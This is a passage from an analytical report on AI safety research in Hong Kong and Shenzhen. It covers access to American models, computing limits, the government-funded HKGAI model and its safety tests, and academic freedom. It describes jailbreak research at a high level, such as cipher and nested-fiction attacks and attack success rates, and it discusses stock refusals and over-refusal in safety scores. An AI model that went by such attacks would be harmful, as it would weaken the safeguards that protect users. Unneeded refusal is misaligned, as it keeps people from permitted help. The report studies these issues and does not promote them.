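Open weights have been the most dependable of the four forms of access. GradSafe and decoupled refusal training both depended on them. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish strong open models, and no American list restricts access to them.

### Which developers exclude Hong Kong

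Researchers usually need an application programming interface (API) to test an attack, because it lets a program send a model thousands of requests and save the replies, which is impractical in a chat window.

OpenAI supports its API in Taiwan and Singapore but not in Hong Kong, Macau or mainland China. It warns that it may block accounts used in unsupported places, and in July 2024 it began blocking traffic from those places more strictly. The hosting company Vercel then told customers whose programs ran on its Hong Kong servers to run them in another region.

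Claude has never been available in Hong Kong either. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic also barred organisations that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported places such as China, wherever they operate. It cited national security and the risk that such companies would train competing models on Claude's answers. The rule would cover an overseas subsidiary of Tencent, so a student who left a Hong Kong laboratory for a Tencent office abroad would not gain access to Claude through the company.

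Enforcement tightened in October 2026, when many Hong Kong users, some with paid subscriptions, reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. They had reached Claude through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. The Russian technology site CNews reported this in *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. The columnist Lam notes in *你付了月費，Claude仍可以一夜收回門匙* that Anthropic had not announced a new ban and seemed to be enforcing its old one. Goldman Sachs had already stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Claude in April, and the cryptocurrency exchange OKX did so in August after Anthropic briefly froze its account, according to The Standard's *Singapore courts over 40 AI firms including Anthropic* (2026).

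Google is more open, and in March 2026 it made the Gemini web app available to everyone in Hong Kong, as Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026) reports. But a June 2026 copy of Google's list of supported locations for the Gemini API and AI Studio, its tool for developers, includes neither Hong Kong nor the mainland. Google directs people in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. Hong Kong researchers can therefore chat with Gemini but have to use Vertex AI to run experiments.

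Researchers may lack access to the newest models for other reasons. In a June opinion column, *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) criticised a cut-off of Anthropic's latest models for all non-Americans. The Hong Kong Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* linked limits at both OpenAI and Anthropic to cybersecurity reviews by the American government. Such limits affect researchers in London or Tokyo as much as those in Hong Kong.

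### How researchers reached the models

Xie and colleagues at HKUST used one lawful route to American models for their self-reminder study. They ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models under Microsoft's own terms. Some of the team worked at Microsoft Research Asia, but a university can also get access through an ordinary contract with a cloud provider.

It is less clear how researchers got access to Claude. Yuan's team in Shenzhen tested Claude 2 in 2023, and Huang's team at HKUST and Lingnan University tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for *GuidedBench*. A co-author or partner company in a place where Claude is available could have run the tests, or the teams could have used a reseller. *TeleAI-Safety*, led by China Telecom's AI institute, includes results for GPT-5, so a mainland team could still use a recent American model by the end of 2025.

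Unofficial access may be enough to finish a paper, but it makes the work less reliable. A company can suspend an account halfway through an experiment, and the researchers may then be unable to repeat a test for a reviewer. An intermediary could also substitute a cheaper model or add its own filter without telling the customer, which would change the attack success rate.

Losing American models as targets matters more than losing them as judges, because researchers need access to GPT-4 to test whether an attack works on it. For judging, they can use DeepSeek-V3, which did better than GPT-4o in Huang's tests. A group in Hong Kong can run it on a local server or rent it from a Chinese cloud company.

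### What the universities have

HKUST has one of the larger university clusters in Hong Kong, SuperPOD, with several hundred H800s. CUHK also has a central cluster, and many professors at both universities buy a few servers for their own groups.

Cyberport, a technology park owned by Hong Kong's government, opened a shared AI supercomputing centre in December 2024 and planned to reach 3,000 petaflops in 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, at the precision common in AI, so the centre would equal roughly 3,000 H100s if its figure uses the same precision. A HK$3 billion government scheme pays part of the cost for universities, start-ups and other approved users.

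A larger centre is planned for the Northern Metropolis, a development area near the border with Shenzhen. Caixin Global reports an investment of HK$23.8 billion, intended to increase the city's computing power 36-fold, but both figures come from a summary it labels as AI-generated. Even with that funding, the operator will need either American licences or enough Chinese chips to achieve the increase.

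Shenzhen relies more on domestic hardware. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in the city, built Cloud Brain II, a machine with 4,096 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. HKGAI has also used Chinese chips. These chips don't require an American licence, but most research code is written for Nvidia's software, so a small group may spend weeks adapting a published method before it can test anything.

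### How much computing the research needs

Attack studies need little money and no advanced chips. CipherChat's full test took 2,189 requests for one code in one language. Xu's team gives a figure of about 3,900 tokens for a cipher attack, and at that rate the test would use about 8.5 million tokens. At OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4, US$30 to US$60 per million tokens, that would cost between US$260 and US$510. The judge would add to the cost.

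Training a model is more expensive than running it, mainly because training needs more memory. Researchers usually store each weight in two bytes when they run a model. When they retrain it, they also keep a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which brings the minimum to about eight bytes per weight. The table applies these figures to chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as the H100 and H800.

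| Task | Eight billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 16 GB, one chip | 140 GB, two chips |
| Retraining every weight | 64 GB, one chip | 560 GB, seven chips |

These are minimums, since the text being processed also takes up memory. To have memory to spare with the larger model, a team would want at least one eight-chip server, and probably two. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less. Either way, HKUST's cluster or Cyberport's centre could have run decoupled refusal training on Llama-3-70B, and the work would have used a tiny part of the computing that the November 2026 rule allows a data centre to rent out.

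Price is a more immediate problem for a single professor. An eight-chip server of this generation has typically cost well over US$200,000, while the average General Research Fund project receives a little over US$100,000 for everything, including staff. An American professor with a grant of that size could not afford the server either.

### Whether scarcity pushed these groups towards jailbreaks

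Jailbreak research in Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew from 2023, a few months after the first chip export rule. A shortage of chips may have pushed researchers toward jailbreaks, since attacks need little computing power. But ChatGPT came out in the same period and would have drawn researchers to the subject with or without export controls.

Several facts suggest that a shortage of chips was not the main cause. Lyu's group at CUHK was looking for errors in language software before October 2022 and published AEON that summer. Researchers with better access did similar work. Wei and colleagues studied jailbreaks at Berkeley, and Deng's team built MultiJail largely in Singapore, which had no general licence requirement for advanced chips at the time (although Alibaba, the team's main employer, is Chinese). The groups in Hong Kong and Shenzhen also moved towards training as the chip rules tightened,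 with decoupled refusal training in 2024 and answer-then-check in 2026, whereas a shortage would be expected to move them away from it.

Both training projects had partners at large companies, Tencent and ByteDance, so chip scarcity may have influenced who could do this work and on what scale. But the Princeton team that studied reasoning models also used small ones, which suggests that ordinary academic budgets explain much of the preference for them.

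The other explanations are better supported. The low cost of the research is the easiest to show, because a doctoral student could test the leading chatbot of 2023 for a few hundred dollars. Backgrounds in software testing and security explain the approaches at CUHK and HKUST better than access to chips does, though the link between Han's earlier research on noisy data at HKBU and jailbreaks that use nested fiction is less obvious.

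Attack research is probably also more common because it is easier to publish. A successful attack on a famous chatbot gives a clear result within weeks, while a defence has to hold against many attacks without making the model less useful. Xu's team found far fewer papers on defence than on attack across the field, so the imbalance is not limited to Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

No published study seems to settle the question. One way to settle it would be to compare what similar groups in Hong Kong and Singapore published before and after October 2022, taking into account their budgets and company partners. Interviews would also help, because researchers know which projects they dropped for lack of chips, and a count of papers would miss those projects.

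## HKGAI: a government-funded model for Hong Kong

Hong Kong's government funded its own model in response to the city's poor access to American ones. Sun Dong, the city's technology secretary, traces the project to early 2023, when ChatGPT was becoming popular but was unavailable in Hong Kong, according to Our China Story's *Hong Kong unveils its first homegrown AI model*. In October 2023, HKUST and four other institutions set up HKGAI with InnoHK funding. Its director, Guo Yike, is also HKUST's provost.

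HKGAI calls its model "sovereign". In *HKGAI-V1*, Sirui Han of HKUST, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define a sovereign language model as one that a nation or region builds, trains and deploys independently, using computers and data under local control. By this definition HKGAI's models are only partly sovereign, because the centre builds them on weights from DeepSeek, a mainland Chinese company.

### From V1 to V3

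Civil servants began using HKPilot, the centre's assistant for drafting and translating documents, in mid-2024. DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and HKGAI adapted it in a little over a month, according to *香港故事丨AI“香港仔”来了* (谢, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. HKGAI launched the adapted model, HKGAI V1, in February 2025. By then, about 70 government departments had tried the centre's tools.

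In March 2025 a property group, Sino Group, and its owners' charitable foundation gave HK$200 million towards HKChat, a chatbot for the public (Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau, *FS witnesses Ng Teng Fong Charitable Foundation and Sino Group donate*, 2025). HKGAI released the free app that November. It answers questions about buses, the weather and local laws in Cantonese, Mandarin and English, and about 90,000 people joined in the first week. By June 2026 it had nearly 750,000 registered users, though some may no longer use it. Nearly 50,000 civil servants in almost 100 departments had tried the office tools by March 2026, according to 陳's *港話通｜港產AI升級更貼地* (2026).

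HKGAI launched V3, built on DeepSeek V4, on 3 June 2026. An official from the Liaison Office, which represents Beijing in Hong Kong, helped open the launch event. V3 runs Agent Workshop, which splits a user's instruction into tasks and uses other programs to carry them out. Guo told Shen, in *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips*, that it worked for 28 hours without interruption in one session to produce a research report.

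HKGAI's V3 can run on Chinese chips because DeepSeek adapted V4 to them. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had checked part of V4's design on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The Standard reports that DeepSeek did not say which chips it had trained V4 on. Running on Chinese chips makes the service less dependent on American export licences, but it does not show that either company could have trained the model without American chips.

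### Which parts are local

The table shows where the main parts of V1 came from.

| Part | Source | Local? |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | DeepSeek | No |
| Fine-tuning data | Mostly public datasets, plus a small new Hong Kong collection | Partly |
| Safety rules | HKGAI's internal guidelines, which require compliance with mainland and Hong Kong law | Mostly |
| Servers | A cluster run by HKGAI, with Nvidia H800 chips | The site and operator are, the chips are not |
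| Search | HKGAI's own databases, with Google and Bing | Partly |

HKGAI built V1 from DeepSeek's model by full-parameter fine-tuning, which can adjust all 685 billion weights. At a minimum of eight bytes per weight, this fills the memory of about 69 H800 chips before any text is added, so most university groups could not use this method. Even so, Han and colleagues accept that DeepSeek's original training determined V1's core abilities and built-in biases.

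At the V3 launch, Sun said the new model was based on locally sourced training data. Since DeepSeek supplied the base weights, this can only apply to the training that HKGAI added.

### Writing local values into the model

In HKGAI's method, people correct the model's answers, and a second model then produces many more corrections. The correction technique comes from Aligner, a method developed by alignment researchers at Peking University.

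1. The team assembled questions and answers about values in Hong Kong, mathematics, computer code and science.
2. Local annotators corrected the answers.
3. The team trained a separate model, HKValue-Aligner, to turn an original answer into its corrected version. The loss is −E[log μ(*c* | *o*, *x*)], where *x* is the question, *o* the original answer, *c* the correction and μ the probability the model gives to it.
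4. HKValue-Aligner corrected many more answers. Each corrected answer and its original formed a pair, with the correction marked as the better one.
5. HKGAI used the pairs for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model that learns people's preferences, called a reward model, has the loss −E[log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*))], where *r* is the score, *w* the better answer, *l* the worse one, and σ a function that turns the gap between scores into a probability.
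6. HKGAI trained V1 to raise its score from this model. A penalty, β·KL(π‖π₀), grows as the trained model π moves away from the starting model π₀, and β sets how much this matters.

Suppose a user asks which side of the road Hong Kong drivers use, and the model answers the right, as on the mainland. An annotator changes this to the left. If the reward model scores the corrected answer 2.0 and the original 0.5, the predicted probability that people prefer the correction is about 82%, and the loss is about 0.20. Equal scores would give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, so training pushes the two scores apart. The penalty in the last step protects V1's general abilities, but it also limits how far local corrections can move the model from its original DeepSeek training.

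The team also trained a model to critique answers. V1 revised its answers in response, producing more pairs for the reward model.

HKGAI brought Hong Kong law and social norms into V1's training through annotators' corrections and internal guidelines, rather than giving the model a written code of law to follow. The finished system also has a guardrail. For a successor, Han and colleagues proposed an independent ethics board and a "constitution" based on the Basic Law (Hong Kong's constitutional document), court precedents and social norms.

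The values in V1 are therefore largely those of the annotators and the staff who wrote the guidelines. Han and colleagues call the number of questions, the consistency of the corrections and the annotators' backgrounds crucial to the design, but give no figures for any of them. They also acknowledge that the annotators may not represent the full range of opinion in Hong Kong. This matters much more for questions on which residents disagree than for settled conventions such as driving on the left.

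### How HKGAI tested the model

On *Beaver-zh-hk*, the Peking University group's safety test for Hong Kong, V1 scored 88.95 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.41, with GPT-4o as the judge. On a general knowledge test, V1 scored 90.44 and R1 scored 90.80, so V1 lost little ability in its local training.

V1 also scored 68.06 on the Flames benchmark, compared with 30.12 for R1. The value training is a more likely cause of the gain than V1's search system, which Han and colleagues credit. They describe Flames as a test that needs up-to-date information, but *Flames* (2023) presents it as a test of whether models keep to human values in Chinese, including Chinese values such as harmony. The score is good but not unusual for a model with this kind of training. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports 65.3% for another model, although the two teams may have scored the test differently.

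HKGAI's own safety test has 300 questions, and people judged the answers. They rated an answer safe if it was ethical, neutral and compliant with the laws of mainland China and Hong Kong, including the national security laws, and unsafe if it was controversial, risky or harmful. The team counted stock refusals separately and compared V1 with ChatGPT and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

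| Questions | Answer | HKGAI V1 | Kimi | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Hong Kong issues | Safe | 79% | 53% | 10.7% |
| | Stock refusal | 4% | 42% | 0.6% |
| | Unsafe | 17% | 5% | 88.7% |
| Instruction attacks | Safe | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| | Stock refusal | 15.5% | 29% | 29% |
| | Unsafe | 16.5% | 6% | 8% |
| Ordinary safety questions | Safe | 82% | 83% | 91% |
| | Stock refusal | 18% | 17% | 8% |
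| | Unsafe | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Han and colleagues conclude that V1 did best on sensitive Hong Kong issues. It gave more safe answers than any other model, but it also gave unsafe ones more than three times as often as Kimi, which avoided them by refusing. Which model is better depends on whether an unsafe answer or a refusal does more harm.

ChatGPT's 88.7% is hard to interpret without seeing the answers. An answer counts as unsafe if it is merely "controversial", so a frank account of a political dispute could get the same label as dangerous advice. ChatGPT gave almost no unsafe answers to ordinary safety questions, which suggests that the 88.7% mostly reflects its politics or tone.

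V1 gave unsafe answers to 16.5% of instruction attacks, the part of the test closest to a jailbreak. That was at least twice the rate of either rival. Han and colleagues suggest that the local training may have created new ways to attack the model. They did not run the same attacks on DeepSeek's original model, so V1 may instead have inherited the weakness. The later *TeleAI-Safety* comparison makes this plausible, since attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded half the time on average.

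Another test used 100 questions on sensitive topics such as historical events, social movements and freedom of expression. DeepSeek V3 refused 56% of them and V1 refused 13%. When V1 could also retrieve documents, it refused none, and the evaluators rated every answer accurate and unbiased. The comparison may overstate V1's advantage. The team also recorded moderation warnings from DeepSeek V3, so they had probably tested it through a service with its own filters, and some of the refusals may not have come from the model.

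V1 scored 81.4% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hong Kong, against 76.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Its lead was much smaller on SafeLawBench, a test of legal safety, at 80.0% against 79.7%. One passage of the V1 paper ranks the model first on SafeLawBench with 80.1%, but the results table and a later discussion put GPT-4o ahead, with 80.3% in the table. Guo co-authored the papers that introduced both tests.

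V1 was much better at recognising a country's values than at expressing them. When it had to choose between statements, it scored above 0.92 out of 1 for China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany. When it wrote its own answers, it scored only about 0.51 for China and Britain. Chatbots mostly write their own answers, so the lower scores are more relevant to users.

### What outsiders can check

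Outsiders can inspect Beaver-zh-hk and enter its questions into HKChat by hand, though the app adds search and moderation to the model. They cannot easily check the most important results, because Han and colleagues call the 300-question test proprietary, print none of its questions, and do not say which versions of ChatGPT and Kimi they used.

It is also unclear how open V3 will be. Li (2026) writes in *Hong Kong updates its first homegrown AI model* that HKGAI will release V3 as open source under the name ClawNet. But HKGAI's own announcement, copied in Finet's *Agentic Hong Kong* (2026), mentions an open-source release only for ClawNet, which HKUST describes as a separate project for building AI agents.

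Legislators have asked mainly about money and efficiency. In April 2025 Johnny Ng asked the Hong Kong government what V1 had cost, how it compared with other models and what HKPilot had saved. The government replied in *LCQ7* that HKGAI's research and operating expenditure was around HK$235 million, but gave no breakdown by model. It had no data on savings and relied on information from HKGAI to compare V1 with other models. None of Ng's questions concerned safety or political content.

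The reply did say that HKGAI would test its systems' security and stability before launching HKChat and invite outside experts to audit them, but it did not promise to publish the results. Such an audit looks for ways to break into a system or make it crash, so even a thorough one might not cover harmful or politically slanted answers.

Guo said at the launch that more than six months of testing had ensured V3's safety, according to HK01's *港產AI大模型「HKGAI」新版嵌「香港文化基因」*. DeepSeek had released the preview of V4 less than six weeks before the launch. Unless HKGAI had early access, most of the testing must have been on an earlier version or on other parts of the system.

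Reporters have tested related chatbots on political topics, but they do not seem to have published similar tests of HKChat. According to Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025), Hong Kong Free Press found that DeepSeek's app echoed Beijing's position on the 2019 protests and Taiwan. When DW asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, the app began to answer, then replaced the text with a suggestion to change the subject. ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* reports similar gaps in SenseChat, SenseTime's Cantonese chatbot.

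These trials are only a rough guide to HKChat. The answer that vanished suggests that DeepSeek's app has a filter, which HKGAI would not receive with the model's weights, but any slant learnt in training would come with the weights unless HKGAI's own training removed it. A reporter could learn a good deal by asking HKChat the same questions. In 2025 a widely shared video appeared to show the government's chatbot speaking poor Cantonese, but Annie Lab's *Misleading* (2025) identified the chatbot as ByteDance's Doubao.

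### The case for a local model and the objections

Supporters of HKGAI argue that foreign commercial models have service restrictions, pose risks to data and fit poorly with Hong Kong life. 谢 describes a man of nearly 80 who asks HKChat how to apply for an old-age allowance and gets a list of the documents he needs. There is also a strong case for civil servants to use a local tool, because they may be drafting papers that the government would not want to send to a foreign company.

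The argument about access weakened when Gemini's web app opened to Hong Kong. According to *Gemini开放香港市场* (陈, 2026), Guo replied that the underlying models now differ little and that the difference lies in serving local needs. He doubted that Google would care about the city's buses, school places or horse racing. This supports a local service more than a local model, since a company could build a similar app by combining local data with any capable model.

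HKGAI also wants to sell services abroad, starting with South-East Asia. It works with the overseas arms of China's three main telecoms companies. Guo says Hong Kong is a good place to adapt mainland technology because its laws and AI governance are close to international practice.

The main objections concern independence, money and representation. HKGAI now relies on a mainland company, DeepSeek, instead of American ones, and it needed a new DeepSeek model for V3. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so HKGAI can keep running the copies it has even if DeepSeek changes its terms, whereas an American company can close an account.

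HK$235 million would fund about 290 average General Research Fund projects. The government could not show savings from HKPilot after months of trials. HKChat is also expensive to run. According to The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations* (2025), Guo said in November 2025 that the centre lacked computing power, that Chinese alternatives cost as much as Nvidia's chips, and that users complained most about slow replies. He had no plans to charge users and expected to rely on donations.

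The objection about representation is harder to resolve with more money or chips. The government funds the centre, HKGAI writes the guidelines, and a small group of annotators decides what counts as a Hong Kong value. Han and colleagues proposed an ethics board with varied members, which would help if it could see the test questions and publish its disagreements.

### Two meanings of safety

Guo said at the V3 launch that technical benchmarks were no longer enough to judge a model, and that "localization and security compliance" made the difference. HKGAI largely treats an answer as safe if it fits local law and norms, while jailbreak researchers test whether refusals hold up under attack. The same answer can therefore be judged differently under the two approaches.

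| Chatbot's answer | HKGAI's test | Jailbreak research |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to make a weapon after the user disguises the request | Unsafe | Successful attack |
| Gives a one-sided opinion on a local political dispute | Unsafe, because it is controversial | Outside the test, because nobody asked for anything harmful |
| Uses a stock phrase to avoid explaining a past protest | Refusal, counted separately | Over-refusal |

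V1 looks far safer than ChatGPT on Hong Kong issues, but ChatGPT looks safer under attack, so the comparison depends on how safety is defined. A government department that chose a chatbot by its score on local values could end up with the one that is easier to jailbreak. A department that relied only on the standard attack suites would not learn whether a chatbot gives Hong Kong residents advice based on mainland law.

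There is little sign that HKGAI works with the jailbreak researchers in Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The V1 paper's 66 references include several to the Peking University group but none to the main jailbreak papers from the two cities. HKUST leads HKGAI, and the researchers behind SelfDefend and GuidedBench are also based there. HKGAI and the jailbreak researchers also share a public funder, the RGC, which gave a grant that helped pay for V1. HKGAI says it has published nearly 700 papers, so some joint work may exist.

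The jailbreak groups and HKGAI could easily start cooperating, because the groups have public attacks that use ciphers, fiction and other languages, and HKGAI has a Cantonese chatbot and annotators who could judge whether its answers are harmful. HKGAI has already taken a step in this direction with ClawNet, which is meant to stop AI agents from acting beyond what their users have authorised. It ran security tests of these agents at its trade fair stand in April 2026, according to HKUST's *Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center Showcases AI Application Achievements* (2026).

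## Academic freedom and politically sensitive research

HKGAI's safety test requires answers to comply with the national security laws. The same laws apply to chatbot researchers in Hong Kong, and critics say the laws have made the city's universities less free. Our World in Data's *Academic freedom index* (2026) defines academic freedom as academics' freedom to research, teach, publish and express opinions without interference, and universities' freedom to run their own affairs.

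Restrictions on academic freedom can take three forms:

- **Formal ban.** A law or written rule forbids a subject or a kind of publication.
- **Institutional pressure.** A government, funder, employer or governing board makes a subject costly to pursue, for example by refusing a promotion or a grant.
- **Self-censorship.** Researchers avoid a subject because they expect trouble, even if nobody has told them to.

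A doctoral student might consider testing how Chinese chatbots answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings. A law might forbid the study, a supervisor might advise against it, or the student might never mention the idea or might find another subject more interesting. All of these lead to no paper, so the absence of a paper does not show why the study wasn't done.

### The security laws and the universities

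China's national legislature imposed the National Security Law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, after the mass protests of 2019. The law created four categories of crime (secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces), punishable by up to life imprisonment. It also requires the Hong Kong government to supervise universities on national security and to promote national security education in them. In March 2024 Hong Kong's own legislature passed the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, which covers treason, sabotage, espionage and external interference. The ordinance also raised the maximum sentence for sedition to seven years, or ten if a foreign force is involved.

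Neither law bans research on chatbots. The most relevant provision is the 2024 ordinance's definition of state secrets, which can include scientific and technological information if disclosing it would be likely to endanger national security. A published test of a commercial chatbot seems far from meeting that definition, but the researcher would have to judge where the limit lies.

Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026) argues that Beijing has restructured the city's government to answer to Communist Party leaders rather than to residents. According to the Hong Kong Herald's copy of the statement, police gained the power in March 2026 to require national security suspects to hand over their device passwords. In June the government authorized the city's leader to treat any criminal act as a national security case. An academic under investigation might have to give police access to unpublished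 data and messages from colleagues abroad.

The universities also added national security education to their courses, and in 2021 CUHK and HKU cut ties with their student unions. That December both universities removed statues that commemorated the Tiananmen killings.

The best-known cases involve individual academics. In 2015 HKU's governing board rejected the promotion of Johannes Chan, a former dean of law, although faculty and students had recommended him, as ChinaFile's *The Future of Autonomy in Hong Kong* (2015) reports. In July 2020 HKU dismissed Chan's colleague Benny Tai, a leader of the 2014 democracy protests, after a court convicted him over those protests. In 2024 another court jailed Tai for ten years under the 2020 security law for organising an unofficial primary election. In 2023 CUHK ended the appointment of Rowena He, a historian of the Tiananmen protests, after immigration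 officials refused to extend her visa.

Johannes Chan's case is an example of institutional pressure. The courts punished Benny Tai for political activity, not for his research. Rowena He's case is the closest to a restriction on a research subject, although officials did not formally ban the subject. All three worked in law or history, and no comparable case in computer science seems to be public.

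Self-censorship is hard to document. In 2024 Human Rights Watch published interviews with about 30 academics and students, many of whom described avoiding sensitive subjects. The Hong Kong government rejected the report. Interviews like these can show that self-censorship happens but not how common it is, because people who agree to speak to a human rights group may be unusually worried, and the most frightened may decline. An anonymous survey of a random sample of academics would give a better estimate, though frightened people might not trust its anonymity.

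### What the indices measure

The Academic Freedom Index (2026) covers 179 countries and territories and draws on ratings by 2,357 scholars. They rate freedom to research and teach, freedom to exchange and publish findings, freedom of academic and cultural expression, universities' autonomy, and campus integrity, which includes matters such as surveillance. A statistical model combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1 and allows for differences between raters, such as some scoring more harshly than others.

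Hong Kong's academic freedom score fell from 0.69 in 2013 to 0.24 in 2023, putting the city in the bottom 10% to 20% of places, according to an April 2024 report on the news site Nordot. Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 update rates Hong Kong "severely restricted" and mainland China "completely restricted", the lowest category. By this measure, academics at CUHK still have more freedom than those at CUHK-Shenzhen.

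Two scores ten years apart cannot show how much of the fall the 2020 law caused. Chan's case came five years before the law, and the index's researchers also found that political polarisation had risen in Hong Kong before the decline, according to Research in Bavaria's *academic freedom unevenly distributed*. The scores are also expert opinions, and experts who read the same news may make the same mistakes. The index's website strongly recommends allowing for uncertainty when comparing places or years. More seriously for this subject, each score covers a whole city, so it cannot show whether a computer science department is freer than a law faculty.

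The 2026 update argues that universities' autonomy protects individual academics. Governments can control research through appointments, funding and hiring, without open repression. Across countries, ratings for autonomy and for freedom to research and teach have a correlation of 0.91. This probably overstates the link, because scholars who think badly of a government may mark it down on both.

The update also reports a fast, steep fall in US university autonomy that intensified in 2025. American research on politics and AI is therefore an imperfect guide to what academics would study without pressure.

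### What the government and universities say

The Basic Law guarantees academic freedom, and the 2020 law restates residents' rights to free speech and publication. Officials cite these guarantees when they reply to critics, and also point to the universities' success. In a November 2026 speech, the education secretary, Choi Yuk-lin, said the city's universities rested on academic excellence, national support and open connectivity, according to *HK global education role grows* (2026). Five of them are in Asia's top ten in one international ranking. The government wants a planned university town near the mainland border to link research with industry and serve national development.

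High rankings and low academic freedom scores can both be accurate, because a university can publish excellent engineering research while its historians avoid certain subjects. The rankings are good evidence that Hong Kong still attracts capable researchers, but they do not measure what those researchers feel free to study.

HKU faced a smaller dispute in 2026 over its plan to turn the campus "Democracy Wall", a place for student posters, into a digital display. Its admissions director said the change would save space and would not interrupt student expression, according to The Standard's *HKU admits 1,800 non-local students amid shifting geopolitics* (2026). Whether students can express themselves as freely as before will depend on who decides what the screen shows.

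### A missing category in two benchmarks

Outsiders can check one case in the jailbreak papers. The cipher study and XSafety took questions from the same Tsinghua University benchmark. Yuan and colleagues describe it as having eight typical safety scenarios and six kinds of instruction attack. Wang and colleagues also give eight scenarios when they review earlier work, but only seven when they describe the data they selected.

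The missing scenario is "Sensitive Topics", which *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* defines as covering sensitive and controversial topics, "especially on politics", on which a model may give biased or misleading answers. The printed example is a question about whether continued American military aid to Ukraine would make the war fiercer. The scenario had 947 of the 8,881 handwritten prompts, more than any other except ethics and morality.

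The Tsinghua team had postponed the release of its prompts on Sensitive Topics, giving no reason in the footnote that announced the delay. It released 100,000 prompts covering the other 13 scenarios. The table compares the four sets of questions.

| Set of questions | Typical scenarios | Instruction attacks | Sensitive Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's full benchmark | 8 | 6 | Included |
| Tsinghua's public release | 7 | 6 | Left out |
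| XSafety | 7, plus common sense from another dataset | 6 | Left out |
| Cipher study | 7 | 4 | Left out |

The postponement seems to have lasted. The Tsinghua group uploaded the data in April 2023 and had changed only the description by late 2024, according to the history of its release, CoAI's *Safety-Prompts* (2023). The group last updated its copy on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Prompts*.

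Yuan's and Wang's teams may still have had access to some of the political prompts. Tsinghua also published a small test set with about a quarter of the handwritten prompts, and its leaderboard used that set to score models on Sensitive Topics. The scores are consistent with a total of 231 political prompts (ChatGPT's 90.04%, for example, is 208 out of 231).

However, the small set did not have enough prompts for either study. XSafety needed 200 prompts for each issue and the cipher study needed 199, but a quarter of the mental health prompts is only about 133. Both teams must have used a larger source, almost certainly the public release, which had no political prompts. XSafety's 13 scenarios match the release exactly. The cipher study did not use everything available, since it also left out two kinds of instruction attack, goal hijacking and prompt leaking.

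The withheld data is therefore enough to explain the gap, and there is no evidence of a political motive at CUHK or CUHK-Shenzhen. But the teams might not have used the category even if the data had been available. Wang and colleagues took their common-sense questions from a second dataset and could have looked for political questions in the same way. They also removed questions tied to China, which would have shrunk a political category but left at least the Ukraine question in it. Neither paper mentions the omission.

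The Sensitive Topics category was meant to catch one-sided answers, so it would not have measured censorship. A chatbot that declined to discuss politics at all would probably have scored well. The Tsinghua team attributes ChatGPT's high overall score partly to the way it rejects risky requests. ChatGPT scored lower on Sensitive Topics than three Chinese models (90.0% against 90.9% to 93.9%), but these scores do not show whether those models gave more balanced answers or refused more often.

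### How researchers measure politics in models

Measuring censorship takes a different kind of test, in which a refusal counts against the model. For example, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 by submitting 646 politically sensitive topics in Mandarin through DeepSeek's paid service in February and March 2025, along with 20 harmless topics for comparison. One form of suppression was an error message about risky content instead of an answer.

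That error comes from a filter on DeepSeek's service, whereas *R1dacted* (2025) studies censorship inside the model itself. It used a language model to write 30 questions that an ordinary user might ask about each sensitive topic, and a classifier to mark each answer as censored or not.

Other studies measure which side a model favors. For *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 19,712 answers on tensions between the United States and China. Because a model that agrees with everything can look biased, they also tested each statement with the two sides swapped. If *a* is a model's agreement with the original statement and *b* its agreement with the swapped version, (*a* − *b*)/2 cancels out the habit of agreeing. For example, a model that scores +1 on both "Country A is more to blame than Country B" and the reverse gets a result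 of 0, so it is agreeable but neutral. A model that scores +1 on the first and −1 on the second gets a result of 1, which shows a preference.

Every model, including the American ones, leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. In that study, 15 of 17 models answered inconsistently across languages, and the Chinese models failed the test.

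Most of Guey's team is at Tsinghua, so mainland academics can publish at least some research on political bias in chatbots. Measuring how far models favour China is probably less risky than documenting what Chinese models refuse to say about Tiananmen.

Western researchers mostly study their own politics. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, 2024) found that most models leaned left or centre-left on American issues, and that a model's size and openness were weak predictors of its behaviour. Another team compared models' predicted votes with real ones in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found that the models were biased against right-wing conservative parties.

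Hong Kong has produced some work of this kind. Yejin Bang, Delong Chen, Nayeon Lee and Pascale Fung at HKUST studied political bias on issues such as reproductive rights and climate change, which are controversial mainly in the United States and other Western countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their study. HKGAI has also measured DeepSeek V3's refusals on sensitive topics to compare it with its own model.

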